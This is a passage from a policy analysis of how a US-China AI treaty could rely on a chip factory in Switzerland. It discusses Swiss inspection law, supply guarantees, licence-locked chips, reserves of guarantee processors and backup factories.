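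Switzerland could also break the agreement. Harack and colleagues warn that a host state can always seize a site by force, even if others control it day to day. For a neutral data centre, they suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the equipment that stores its secrets. At a factory, the parties could keep the cryptographic keys that mark a chip as genuine outside the host country. Whoever seized the plant could still make chips, but the other party's systems would reject them.

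The agreement would also have to deal with Article 271. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of the bilateral treaties in its dataset. Inspectors come from an institution in 4.9 percent of bilateral treaties and 47.4 percent of multilateral ones. The inspectors in a treaty between the United States and China would therefore most likely be American and Chinese officials, and Article 271 would forbid them to work without permission.

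The Federal Council never gave such permission for Cold War export controls, so the two powers should obtain standing permission before they build the factory. Approving each visit separately could become another way to delay deliveries. The standing permission should also cover Article 273, so that Swiss employees could answer inspectors' questions about production without risking prosecution for revealing business secrets. Switzerland could limit the permission to the factory and keep foreign investigators out of the rest of its industry.

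### Supply duties

The treaty could require both powers to keep equipment and licences available to the factory and forbid them from asking the host to stop deliveries. One variant would put an international authority in charge of licensing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses shared export controls of this kind for chips and major components, but describes them as difficult to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

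A supply duty would be more credible if breaking it brought the offender no advantage. For example, the treaty could let China install AI chips without guarantee processors if deliveries stopped through no fault of its own, as long as it accepted other inspections in the meantime. The United States could then no longer hold back China's new data centres by stopping deliveries, and a stop would reduce its ability to monitor them. But China might welcome a stop as a way to escape the stricter rule, or even secretly cause one. An agreed panel would have to establish quickly who was responsible, and the treaty would need rules for the period before the panel decided.

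The parties should also separate the supply of chips from control over chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that would stop working unless someone renewed their operating licences. If the factory or its host issued these licences, pressure on Switzerland could shut down existing data centres as well as delay new ones.

### Stockpiles and a second site

Reserves would give the parties time to find another supplier. China would need 6 million guarantee processors in stock if it installed 2 million AI chips a year, each with one processor, and a replacement factory took three years to build. If a second factory could take over within six months, 1 million would be enough. The reserve would need to be renewed regularly, because a processor designed for one generation of AI chips might not fit the next.

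The parties would also have to decide where to store the chips. Chips stored in Switzerland would be vulnerable to the same pressure as new deliveries. China could rely on chips stored on its own territory, but the Americans would worry that Chinese engineers might study or alter them. A warehouse in China under joint guard would be a reasonable compromise. The IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan is a closer precedent for this than the agency's headquarters. The agency has owned the reserve since 2019 and keeps it for countries whose normal supply fails for reasons beyond their control.

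Harack and colleagues suggest placing neutral data centres in several countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to shut its centre down. The same reasoning applies to factories, but a second factory would help much less if it depended on the same American machines. The Soviet bloc had three neutral suppliers in the 1980s, but this did not protect its access to technology because all three needed American goods. Two factories would be safer if they had different equipment suppliers and their hosts did not depend on the same great power.

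Aarne and Petrie suggest a two-processor device whose production the United States and China would divide between them. Either could still cut off the other, but it would have to expect the same in return, and it would have no neutral government or company to pressure.
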